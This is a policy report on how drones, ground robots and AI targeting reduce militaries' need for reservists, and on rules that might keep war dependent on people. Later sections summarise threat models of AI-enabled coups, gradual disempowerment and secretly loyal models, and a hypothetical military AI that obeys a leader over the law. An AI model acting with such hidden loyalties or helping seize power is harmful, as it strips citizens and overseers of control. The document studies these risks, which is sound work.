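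The 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the leading users of ground robots, moved 30 tons with them in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). If a soldier can carry 30 kilograms, 300 tons is 10,000 loads. The brigade also says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Six robots were destroyed trying to reach one trapped soldier, and the seventh brought him back alive.

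These robots need few drivers. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said his unit had driven one robot for 88.5 hours over 18 trips in a month, or about five hours per trip. If that is typical, 30,000 missions take about 150,000 hours of driving, which 750 operators could cover in a month at 200 hours each. Loading and repair take more people, but the work no longer requires thousands of soldiers to cross open ground.

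According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*, the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground robots handled up to 80 percent of its supply in summer, but their share fell to about 50 percent when the weather worsened and robots ran short.

The US Army put supply and medical evacuation mainly in its reserves, so robots that do these jobs could eventually weaken the military need for a call-up, but they have not done so yet. Ukraine's robots cover the last few miles from nearby bases, whereas an American force overseas would also have to run ports, haul fuel long distances and bring its own repair teams. The US Army has made robotic supply and evacuation a priority, but two of its earlier robot programs stalled over cost or the vehicles' ability to survive.

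### Launch, piloting and supervision

Reapers can now take off and land automatically. Until 2025, the 11th Attack Squadron in Nevada taught crews to do this by hand. *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* (O'Shea, 2026) describes how the squadron gave up that training and began flying combat missions in October 2025. "From a manpower perspective, we got a lot bigger," its director of operations told O'Shea. Demand for Reapers was rising, so the Air Force used the automation to fly more.

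The Air Force is also trying to reduce the number of crews. *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict* (Roza, 2024) reports that one crew controlled three Reapers in a test in December 2023. If every crew did that, a patrol would need about 7 pilots and sensor operators at mission control instead of 20. But its total staff would fall only 6 percent, from 212 to 199, because most of them do other jobs.

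Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, whose route-planning software lets one pilot handle up to five bomber drones in combat. Each drone flies itself to the target for 25 minutes or more, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up the strike. If each bomber would otherwise have its own crew of three, and the five crews share one pilot but are otherwise unchanged, the five drones need 11 people instead of 15.

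With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if the enemy jams the radio link. A Ukrainian developer who sells the software says it makes an FPV drone two to four times as effective. If he is right, a unit could destroy the same number of targets with a quarter to half as many flights, though the pilot would still have to find each target.

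Full autonomy remains rare. Bidochko cites the head of a robotics company, who expects it in no more than 1 percent of the systems used in combat. Each additional drone generally still needs another operator. Ground robots are especially hard to automate because they must cross craters, mud and ruins. Most can drive themselves only over short stretches where they lose contact with the operator. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), carrying the computers needed for such terrain makes a robot expensive, while computing elsewhere leaves it dependent on a radio link.

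This helps explain why robots have replaced far more porters than infantry. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, combat accounts for only 2 percent of ground-robot missions. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days. But when Ukraine attacked Russian lines with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, Russian drones defeated the robots, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

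### Intelligence, communications and command

Of the 212 people behind a US patrol, 95 work in intelligence, more than in any other part of the operation. Much of their work is watching video and picking out what matters, which software can increasingly do. Ukraine uses AI to compare satellite images, drone video and reports from the ground, and to suggest targets to commanders, according to CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*.

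Israeli officers used to identify about 50 targets a year in Gaza by hand. An AI system called Gospel can produce more than 100 a day, over 700 times as many. Analysts still had to review the suggestions, and commanders kept asking for more targets. One analyst admitted to spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". People can therefore keep their jobs in targeting after software has taken over most of the judgment.

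Keeping uncrewed weapons in contact with their operators may be creating work. Ukrainian ground-robot crews switch among radio, satellite links, fiber-optic cable and relay drones, depending on the terrain and Russian jamming. Since mid-2026 Russia has used new equipment to jam Starlink, the satellite service that many crews depend on. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, guest writer Richard Drake cites an estimate that drones need new software, sensors or radios every 6 to 12 weeks to stay effective. Someone has to design and install these updates, and operators have to learn them.

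Command also takes many people. The Guardian's list includes 39 leaders for one patrol, more than the number of pilots and sensor operators. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* describes some of the planners' work, such as arranging launch sites, checking the rules for using force and making sure crews are qualified for the region. Ukraine has moved part of this work into Delta, a computer system for planning and tracking missions. Officers can see the same live picture and coordinate directly, without passing every request through the hierarchy.

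### Will drones keep needing so many people?

*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that Western governments are wrong to expect future wars to need few people. It says that when two well-matched countries fight for survival, each answers the other's machines with more of its own, and in the end only large numbers of soldiers can decide the war. Among the failed predictions it cites is a British intelligence analyst's 2017 claim that the United States would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025.

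Ukraine's experience supports much of this argument. The country has some of the world's most advanced drone units and is still short of soldiers. The Reaper squadron and the Israeli analysts give another reason for caution, because in both cases automation led the military to do more of the same work instead of using fewer people.

Those who think the need for people is temporary can point to the speed of change. Monthly robot missions in Ukraine quadrupled in nine months. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands a Ukrainian corps, argues that ground robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026 and eventually by up to 80 percent. The defense ministry wants robots to do all front-line supply, according to Small Wars Journal. These are still hopes, but the supply target looks much less ambitious than it would have in 2024.

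A rough calculation for the US patrol suggests that both sides are partly right. If automatic takeoff and landing replaced all 8 launch and recovery pilots and sensor operators, one crew flew three aircraft, and AI did half the work of the 42 video and signals specialists, the staff would fall from 212 to about 170. Much larger cuts are possible, but they would require new aircraft that need little maintenance and a different organization with fewer leaders and coordinators, as well as better software.

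For the Abrams Doctrine, the total number of people matters more than the number per drone. Even at 212 people per patrol, the entire Reaper operation takes about 12,000 people, a small fraction of the Gulf War call-up. The Reaper force also routinely flies around the clock, so a president can move some of its patrols to a new war without assembling a larger force.

*Ghost in the Machine* may be right that a war between major powers would eventually need many more soldiers. But it also predicts that machines will make wars easier to start and harder to finish. If so, a large call-up would again come too late to affect the decision to fight.

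### Soldiers, reservists and company employees

Full-time airmen do most of the work on US Reapers, but reservists do a substantial share. In 2016 a typical active squadron could fly five patrols and a reserve squadron up to three. Norton counted 41 part-time posts for every 15 full-time ones in a typical reserve squadron. Reserve units still fly Reapers, and one in Arizona has provided more than 93,000 hours of combat support, according to the Air National Guard's *214th Attack Group MQ-9 Lands at Davis-Monthan in Historic Flight*.

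Calling up these reservists would be less noticeable than sending a truck company overseas. Pilots and analysts can work from a base in the United States, and some could go home after each shift. Their employers would still have to do without them, but people in their towns would not see them leave and would have little reason to fear for their lives. The people most likely to go abroad are those who launch, land and repair the aircraft. They make up about 30 percent of the staff on the Guardian's list, and automatic landing reduces their number.

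Contractors already do some of the work abroad. Norton found that the Air Force used them mainly to maintain deployed drones, and that some special units also hired them for launch and recovery. When the Air Force had enough aircraft but too few people, it paid companies to fly government-owned Reapers. Contractors had similarly reduced the need for reservists in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In Ukraine the line between soldiers and civilians is much less clear. Civilian volunteers build drones in garages, teach at drone schools and sometimes fly reconnaissance missions. A senior army commander told Matlack and colleagues that about 80 percent of the people involved in the war were civilians. More than 200 companies make ground robots, and some of their engineers have to work near the front because the robots are updated so often. A rule that reserved certain military jobs for reservists would not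 cover most of these people.

Israel depended on reservists with technical skills. Early in the Gaza war, its army's use of AI strained the country's computer servers, possibly in part because the call-up had taken many people from technology companies. The call-up hurt the economy, but the army worked around the strain on servers by buying more computing from foreign cloud providers.

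## Existing rules that require human judgment or human staff

Some U.S. rules require a person to exercise judgment over the use of a weapon, and others reserve certain jobs for soldiers or set a minimum number of people or units. The Abrams Doctrine depends on a war needing a great many people. The judgment rules require very few, and although the staffing rules cover many more, Congress and the Pentagon have repeatedly loosened them.

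### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June President Trump ordered a new version by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the details below come from the 2023 text.

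The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks.

Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but its other requirements partly clarify the phrase. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or prompt the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and turn the weapon's functions on and off.

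The directive does not require anyone to approve each target. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy any tank it finds in one valley over the next two hours has exercised judgment by choosing the weapon, the place and the time. The directive also sets no minimum number of operators per weapon. It excludes unarmed vehicles, so it does not protect the jobs of truck drivers and medics, which the Army put mainly in its reserves.

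### Who reviews a weapon, and who can waive the review

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and that lawyers have examined the weapon. A major change to a weapon's software, mission or targets requires a new review.

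Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review by senior officials "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized as a loophole. The requirement for human judgment would still formally apply, but the senior officials would not have to check that the weapon met it.

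Outsiders cannot easily tell how much effect the review has. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for any that did. The Pentagon was no more forthcoming after the 2023 update, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

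Congress has since required the secretary of defense to tell the defense committees about any waiver within 30 days, under a provision reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must identify the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The requirement also covers any later version of the directive. The provision gives the committees no power to block a waiver, and the military could use the weapon before they hear of the waiver.

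### The rewrite ordered in 2026

Trump's order of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), requires the directive to be reviewed yearly as well as updated. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but may adopt only systems that people can monitor and correct. The order does not set the number of people needed for that job. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked whether 90 days was enough time to study how a new directive might affect the risk to American troops, including from friendly fire (Gallego, 2026).

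Analysts disagreed about how much to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended only tighter definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that officials apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to drones and missiles and overlook the software that commands them. That software can combine reports from many sensors, choose targets and assign a drone to each. A review of the drone alone could miss where the decision to strike was made.

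AI suppliers had also tried to require human control through their contracts. Early in 2026 the Pentagon began requiring them to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must now ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on.

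The directive is Pentagon policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A statute would be harder to change, and in June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defense bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

### Human control of nuclear weapons

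Congress has gone slightly further on nuclear weapons. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision includes no penalty or ban on spending. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred the government from paying for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

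The executive branch had a firmer rule in a framework issued with President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, which prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's decisions about nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's and its "associated guidance". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticized the change for leaving no comparable framework in place. The nuclear prohibition seems to have been rescinded too, unless the new memorandum's classified annex or another policy restores it.

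Even a perfectly enforced rule would involve few people. The Air Force keeps about 400 nuclear missiles ready in underground silos and controls them from 45 launch centers, each with two officers on duty, so about 90 people at a time are enough to operate the whole force. Neither officer can launch a missile alone, which is a sensible protection against accidents and rogue officers. But the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and he does not need the agreement of Congress or the public.

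### Judgment without participation

One officer could approve a thousand strikes and still satisfy a rule that a human must decide. One Israeli analyst admitted to spending 20 seconds on each target in Gaza. At that rate, a thousand approvals would take less than six hours.

More careful review would not require many more people. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the roughly 3,000 targets that the United States hit early in the war with Iran would take 500 hours, which six people could do in eleven eight-hour days. This review could save many civilians and would make it clearer who was responsible for a mistake. But a president could find six qualified officers without calling up reservists.

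Software is likely to reduce the number of people needed further. CSIS counts three to six people to carry out a strike with one small drone in Ukraine and considers software the only way to reduce that number. Directive 3000.09 would not prevent the military from giving all but one of those jobs to machines.

The remaining person may also have little influence. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that software that sorts information and ranks options can narrow a commander's choices before anyone reviews them. They say this has already happened in military intelligence and surveillance. Slower work used to force officers to pause and think, and AI removes much of that delay. They see less danger in autonomy itself than in people who watch passively and no longer know who is responsible.

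Annett and Giordano therefore want people involved earlier and at fixed points. Commanders would have to stop for a human decision whenever an operation reached a defined level of escalation. The software would show how it had produced its recommendations and keep a record for auditors. For the most autonomous systems, where no one can intervene in time, people would exercise judgment beforehand through design, testing and limits on what the systems may do.

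This addresses the problem of nominal approval well. Three officials who spend weeks on a weapon's design probably have more influence over what it does than an analyst with 20 seconds per target. The directive's first review already works this way, if the Pentagon uses it. Stopping at each level of escalation also comes fairly close to what the Abrams Doctrine's supporters want, a forced pause before a war gets bigger. But only officers and officials would take part, and the public might never learn of it.

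### Which jobs need soldiers

The Pentagon's Instruction 1100.22, issued in 2010, sets out how the services decide whether a job should go to a soldier, a civilian employee or a contractor. It reserves combat for the military. Only soldiers or government employees may do other work that involves the government's authority, such as making policy or controlling how it spends money. Contractors can compete for much of the rest, and cost matters a good deal in deciding who gets it. Section 129a of Title 10 requires the Pentagon to have such a policy and to give limiting risk priority over saving money.

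The services enforce the instruction mainly on themselves, by recording a reason for how they fill each post. They have had plenty of room to interpret it, as the Pentagon's heavy use of contractors in Iraq showed. It has also become harder to define what counts as combat. When companies flew Reapers for the Air Force, they gathered intelligence and left the firing of weapons to airmen, but their video could still help someone else choose a target.

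The instruction sorts the jobs that exist but does not require the military to have any particular number of them, which is a more basic limit for a force that relies on AI. If the Army replaced a truck company with robots, no drivers' jobs would be left to reserve for soldiers. The instruction would apply to the people who supervised and repaired the robots, and many of them could be contractors.

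Staff numbers can also change greatly under the same rules. Section 129a forbids the Pentagon to cut its civilian workforce without first analyzing how the cuts would affect readiness and the strain on troops. In 2025 the Pentagon set out to shrink that workforce by 5 to 8 percent anyway, largely through a hiring freeze and voluntary departures.

The Pentagon is creating military jobs for robotics. A memorandum of 30 November 2026 set a 4 December deadline for giving the services guidance on robotics career fields, as part of the plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The services could put many of these specialists in the reserves, but the memorandum does not require it. Trump's June memorandum also ordered work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve". Despite the name, this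 would be a pool of AI experts from outside the government who could help in a crisis without a military call-up.

### Minimum numbers of people and units

Congress has sometimes set minimum sizes for the armed forces by law. The table lists three of these rules and a related rule that protects National Guard units.

| Rule | What it protects | How it was loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum end strengths, 1996 | Full-time troops, at first 495,000 in the Army | Congress changed the numbers often and repealed the rule in 2022 |
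| Marine Corps organization, 1952 | Three combat divisions and three air wings | The Marines planned in 2020 to cut 12,000 people but kept all six formations |
| Aircraft carriers, 2006 | 12 ships, soon reduced to 11 | Congress let the Navy operate 10 from 2012 to 2017 |
| Governors' consent | The organization of Guard units within a state | Congress waived consent for some space units in 2024 |

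A service that recruits too few people can fall well short of its authorized end strength. The 1996 law tried to create a floor by barring the Pentagon from spending money to cut the active forces below set levels. Congress repeatedly changed the Army's floor to match the size it was funding, raising it to 547,400 during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and then lowering it.

The legal minimum for the Army's size could prevent the Pentagon from deliberately shrinking the force, but not a shortfall in volunteers. In fiscal 2022 the Army missed its recruiting goal by about 15,000 and finished the year with about 466,000 active soldiers, below the required 485,000. Congress repealed the minimum in December 2022 and authorized 452,000 soldiers for fiscal 2023.

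Rules that count units or ships protect human staffing even less. The Marines could give up three infantry battalions and all their tanks because the law does not say how many people a division must have. The Navy designed its newest carriers to sail with several hundred fewer sailors than the older ones. A future division could consist largely of machines and still count toward the legal minimum.

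A legal minimum on troop numbers also does not guarantee that a war will need those troops. A president could keep 450,000 soldiers at their bases while uncrewed aircraft did the fighting. The Army depended on reservists because of the jobs they held, and almost none of these laws keeps those jobs in the reserves.

In the early 2020s, Congress barred the Air Force, one year at a time, from reducing the number of KC-135 tankers assigned to flying missions in its reserve components. A long bombing campaign needs those tankers, so the rule preserved the military's dependence on reservists, though legislators may have cared more about bases in their states. The war with Iran showed that a president can use those crews without much public notice.

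Federal law also generally requires a governor's approval before the Pentagon changes the organization of a Guard unit located entirely in the governor's state. In December 2024 Congress let the Air Force move several Air National Guard space units into the Space Force without that approval, although nearly every governor had objected. A governor might use the same law to resist replacing a Guard truck company with robots, but Congress could waive it again.

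## Proposals to keep people necessary in AI-heavy forces

Researchers and members of Congress have proposed new rules on AI and war, and Congress could extend the reserve model to drone crews. Staffing rules are fragile because better software can make them ineffective without anyone breaking or repealing a law. Rules based on how much force a president uses are more durable, but they involve far fewer citizens.

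### Leaders who no longer need people

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to stay in power, and this need spreads power through society, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. Soldiers can also refuse illegal or unethical orders. Forethought argues that AI could remove these limits if it could replace these people and obeyed only one leader or a small group. Forethought worries most about the armed forces, where robots might one day fully replace soldiers.

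Forethought is concerned with leaders who seize power at home, whereas the Abrams Doctrine is about wars abroad. Both rest on the idea that a leader who needs many people has to keep their cooperation. For Forethought, the restraint is that soldiers may refuse an order. Under the doctrine, reservists are expected to obey, and the restraint comes from their families, employers and representatives, who will ask what the war is for. Replacing active-duty infantry with robots would therefore remove people who might refuse an order but would hardly change the need for a call-up. Replacing the Army Reserve's truck drivers would weaken both restraints, because it would also reduce the need for a call-up.

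Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them, and that this reason weakens as AI takes over people's work, even without a coup and even if elections continue. It is uncertain how much such dependence restrains a government from going to war. In the data Margulies studied, countries with conscription did not start fewer conflicts than others.

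Forethought proposes several rules for military AI. The systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone break it. No single person should control enough of them to take over the country, so orders should pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior ones. Judges might also be able to veto orders. The military should develop its systems with AI from several independent companies, in case one company's models are secretly loyal to someone. The government should also closely oversee any use of powerful AI to develop weapons. Forethought says it is very unsure which rules would work best.

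It suggested that contracts would help such rules last, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Pentagon's demand in 2026 that suppliers accept any lawful use of their models made that look optimistic, since a government can still refuse to buy on the old terms.

### Five kinds of rule

Some rules would keep a president dependent on large numbers of people, while others would require only the consent of a few. The table compares five kinds.

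| Rule | Where it comes from | What a president would need | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential crews in the reserves | Extension of the reserve model | A call-up | Automate the jobs or hire contractors |
| A minimum number of people per machine | Extension of the reserve model | Enough people, whether or not they have work to do | Waive the minimum |
| Control spread among several authorities | Forethought, for senior officials; extension of the reserve model, for state Guards | Agreement from several officials or governors | Appoint agreeable officials or take Guard units into federal service |
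| Legal triggers that count the force used | Bills in Congress | A vote in Congress | Claim self-defense or dispute the law |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Forethought | An order the AI accepts as lawful | Obtain a favorable legal opinion or replace the AI |

No bill proposes these extensions of the reserve model, but they are worth examining because they show whether Abrams's structure could survive automation.

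### A fleet of 1,000 drones

Suppose the Pentagon has 1,000 drones and each takes 10 people to operate, including mechanics, analysts and relief crews. (A Reaper takes far more.) Suppose also that Congress has put 6,000 of these 10,000 jobs in the reserves and 4,000 in the active component. The active crews can operate only 400 drones, so a president who wants to use more has to call up reservists.

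The limit of 400 drones is the number of active crew members divided by the number of people each drone needs. Automation raises the limit by making crews smaller. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the law also reserved 60 percent of the jobs for reservists, however many jobs there were.

| People per drone | Drones the active crews can operate | Reservists needed for the whole fleet | Reservists needed under a 60 percent rule |
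|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 666 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 800 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | All 1,000 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 3 | All 1,000, with 1,000 people to spare | 0 | 1,800 |

Without the 60 percent rule, the check fails once a drone needs only 4 people, because the 4,000 active crew members can then operate the whole fleet. At 3 people per drone, 3,000 of them would be enough. The president no longer needs the 6,000 reservists, even though Congress has not voted on anything and all of them may still be on the payroll.

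The call-up also shrinks much faster than the crews do. Going from 10 people per drone to 5 cuts the number of reservists needed from 6,000 to 1,000, because the active crews fill the remaining jobs first. The public would probably stop noticing the call-up well before the military stopped needing it, since even 6,000 people would be less than 3 percent of the number the services called up for the Gulf War.

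The dependence could last longer in a long war if crews had to rotate. If only half the active crew members could serve at a time, they could operate 200 drones at first, and the check would last until each drone needed only 2 people. But the Pentagon might not have to rotate crews this way, because those who work from bases at home need less time to recover than soldiers who spend a year in Iraq.

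The 60 percent rule would keep the limit at 400 drones, because with 3 people per drone the active component could have only 1,200 crew members. But the largest possible call-up would fall to 1,800 people. The military would also have to find other work for 2,800 trained active crew members. A president could order them back to the drones in a crisis unless the law forbade it.

The rule would also need an accurate count of the crew each drone needs. If the Pentagon kept reporting 10 people per drone when 3 were enough, it could keep 4,000 active crew members and run the whole fleet with them. Congress would have to have GAO or another outside auditor check the figure regularly. It would also have to limit the use of contractors, who took over much of the support work in Iraq.

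A simpler rule would let active crews operate at most 400 drones, no matter how few people they needed to do it. The military could still get around this limit by improving the drones. If new software doubled the number of targets each drone could destroy, 400 drones could destroy as many as 800 could before. Congress would therefore have to revise the limit often, perhaps in the annual defense authorization act.

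The military might also spend the savings from automation on more drones, which would bring back the need for reservists without restoring the check. At 3 people per drone, a fleet of 2,000 would need 6,000 people, 2,000 of them reservists. But the active crews alone could operate 1,333 drones, more than three times as many as before, so a president could fight a much larger war before calling up reservists.

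Congress could instead fix the crew at 10 people per drone. That would preserve both the limit of 400 drones and the call-up of 6,000 people. But once a drone needed only 3 people, the other 7 would be unnecessary.

### Governors and senior officials

Congress could also divide the fleet among the 54 National Guard organizations, giving each about 18 or 19 drones. This would do little to restrain a president under current law, because presidents do not need the governors' consent to use Guard units in a war.

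To make the division matter, Congress would have to give governors a veto over the use of their drones abroad. A governor's refusal would be public, and the governor would have to answer to voters for it. But governors from the president's party might approve the use, and if half of them did, he would still have about 500 drones. A veto could also let a few states weaken the country's defenses in a war that most Americans supported, and opponents would argue that it violated the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

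Forethought's version, which requires several senior officials to approve an order, is easier to reconcile with a national chain of command. It is a sensible protection against one person misusing the armed forces at home, but it would do less to stop an unpopular war abroad, because a president chooses many of the officials whose approval would be needed. Judges are more independent, but courts have been very reluctant to decide disputes over war powers. Approval by a handful of people would also give the public no particular reason to notice the war.

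### Laws that count force used

Bills in Congress would set a limit on war that applies regardless of how many people the war needs or endangers. Senators Chris Murphy (a Democrat), Mike Lee (a Republican) and Bernie Sanders (an independent) introduced the National Security Powers Act in July 2021. Members of both parties introduced a similar bill in the House that September.

The Senate bill's definition of hostilities covers "any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against United States forces", according to Just Security's *A Giant Step Forward for War Powers Reform* (2021). It applies in any domain, even if the force is remote or intermittent, so it could include a lethal cyberattack. A president could not avoid it by arguing that the people under attack could not shoot back. Protect Democracy's *The Bipartisan and Bicameral Congressional Push to Rebalance National Security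 Powers* (2021) concludes that Obama would have needed authorization for the Libyan campaign under either bill. The boat strikes would clearly meet the Senate bill's definition too.

Both bills let a president act alone only in self-defense and similar emergencies, and they give him 20 days instead of 60 to obtain authorization. The Senate bill allows another 10 if the safety of the troops requires it. If he hasn't obtained authorization by the deadline, funding stops automatically. If Trump had claimed self-defense when he attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, funding would have stopped on 20 March, or on 30 March if he had certified a need for the Senate bill's extra days. Both dates fall before the ceasefire on 7 April.

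Under the automatic cutoff, the president would need a simple majority in each house to continue a war, whereas Congress now needs enough votes to override a veto if it wants to stop one. The Anti-Deficiency Act also makes it illegal for officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. A president could still argue that the cutoff did not apply, which is one reason the House bill would make it easier to take such disputes to court.

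The bills would also define what it means to "introduce" forces into hostilities. FCNL explains that presidents have sometimes argued that forces already in an area when fighting began were never introduced into hostilities. That argument would apply easily to uncrewed weapons, which a military could leave in place for years with few people nearby.

Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, suggests a different solution. He would add "capabilities" to the War Powers Resolution's references to "armed forces", so that the law more clearly covered attacks that send no people abroad. The law's time limit would also start when the United States violated another country's sovereignty, meaning that it tried to cause a military effect on that country's territory without consent. This would exclude spying but cover a cyberattack that disabled a radar network without killing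 anyone.

However, a definition based on sovereignty is a poor substitute for one based on lethal force, because boats in international waters are not on any country's territory and a government can consent to drone strikes on its own soil. *Amendment to H.R. 7006* (Stansbury, January 2026) used a definition that included exchanges of fire and confrontations that violate another nation's sovereignty. The amendment applied only to the Western Hemisphere. It would have covered an operation like the raid on Venezuela, but probably not attacks at sea on boats that could not return fire.

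A July bill from the Office of Representative Larson (2026) would add a ban on federal funds for hostilities that violate the War Powers Resolution. The ban would make violations harder to sustain, but by itself it would not stop a president from claiming that an operation did not count as hostilities.

The Senate bill would also require Congress to approve a national emergency within 30 days and renew it every year, for at most five years, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Chris Murphy. This bears directly on the Abrams Doctrine because the partial mobilization for Iraq and Afghanistan relied on such an emergency, which would have expired by 2006 under this rule. Congress would surely have approved it at first, but it would have had to vote again every year while reservists were dying in Iraq. The limited call-up of 200,000 people would remain available because it doesn't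 require an emergency.

Presidents have strong reasons to oppose these changes. Protect Democracy counts nine attempts by Congress in 2019 and 2020 to overrule President Trump on wars, arms sales and emergencies, and he vetoed all nine. It also notes that even presidents who favored reform before taking office have resisted it as president. Joe Biden proposed similar ideas as a senator, but neither bill became law during his presidency.

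The Democrats' victory in November 2026 improves the chances of reform only slightly. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, points out that Democrats will lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster on their own, let alone a veto. Just Security judged in May that broad reform was unlikely under Trump, but that Congress might attach parts of it to a must-pass bill.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

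Forethought wants military AI to be able to refuse orders, as the soldiers it replaces can. Current systems follow instructions and leave legal questions to their operators. Forethought proposes that autonomous systems judge the legality of some orders themselves, even when a commander insists that the orders are legal. It recognizes that armed forces may be reluctant to trust machines with such decisions.

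The instructions would be hard to write. Forethought imagines a military robot that developers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without telling it which comes first. When the two conflict, it sometimes obeys the head of state. Putting the law first would settle that case but leave open who decides what the law requires. Forethought also wants several independent groups to test the systems in a wide range of situations, since a rule that seems clear may fail in an unexpected one.

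The War Powers Resolution shows how hard this could be. Suppose a president ordered an AI system to continue a bombing campaign on the 61st day, and his lawyers said the strikes were not hostilities. The system would continue if it deferred to them, but would probably stop if it relied on the 1973 House committee report. Whoever wrote its instructions would in effect decide a dispute that Congress and presidents have not settled in more than fifty years. A definition in law, like the one in the Senate bill, would give the system much less room for error.

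Human crews have not enforced the time limit either, since the strikes on Iran continued past it. Soldiers are more likely to refuse a plainly criminal order, such as one to shoot prisoners, than an order whose legality government lawyers dispute. It is reasonable to expect the same of AI at first. AI would then be a useful safeguard against atrocities and coups, but a weak one against wars that lawyers can defend. It would do nothing to stop a war that Congress had authorized, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

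A refusal inside a classified system could also remain secret, while people would notice hundreds of reservists leaving a town. Forethought suggests that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Congress could extend that idea by requiring military AI systems to notify the defense committees whenever they refuse an order on legal grounds. Legislators would then learn of the dispute even if a commander found another way to carry out the order.

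### Objections

Any of these rules could slow the response to an attack, but past short operations suggest that the delay would usually do little harm. Presidents have filed nearly 40 unclassified reports on hostilities that they described as responses to threats, protection of Americans or rescues. Of those operations, 30 ended within one or two days, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*. A 20-day limit would not have affected those 30. In the hypothetical fleet, a president could also use 400 drones immediately.

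A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be a harder case. If China did not attack American forces, the exception for self-defense might not apply, and the United States could lose days while Congress debated. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after September 11, but both votes followed attacks on Americans. Supporters of the bills can answer that the Constitution gives this kind of decision to Congress, though they would still have to accept that a late decision might be worse.

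The moral objection is more serious for rules that keep people in danger. If a country required human porters or medics for work that Ukraine now gives to ground robots, in order to keep war politically difficult, it would be accepting deaths that a machine could have prevented. Defenders of such a rule could say that wars that are politically easy to wage also kill people, most of them foreigners, as the boat strikes have. But porters and medics would almost certainly die under the rule, and it is speculative whether it would prevent any wars.

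Reservists could take part without being exposed to danger, for example by operating drones from bases in the United States, although their absence would then attract less attention. Legal triggers avoid this problem because they apply when a president uses force, whether or not any American is at risk.

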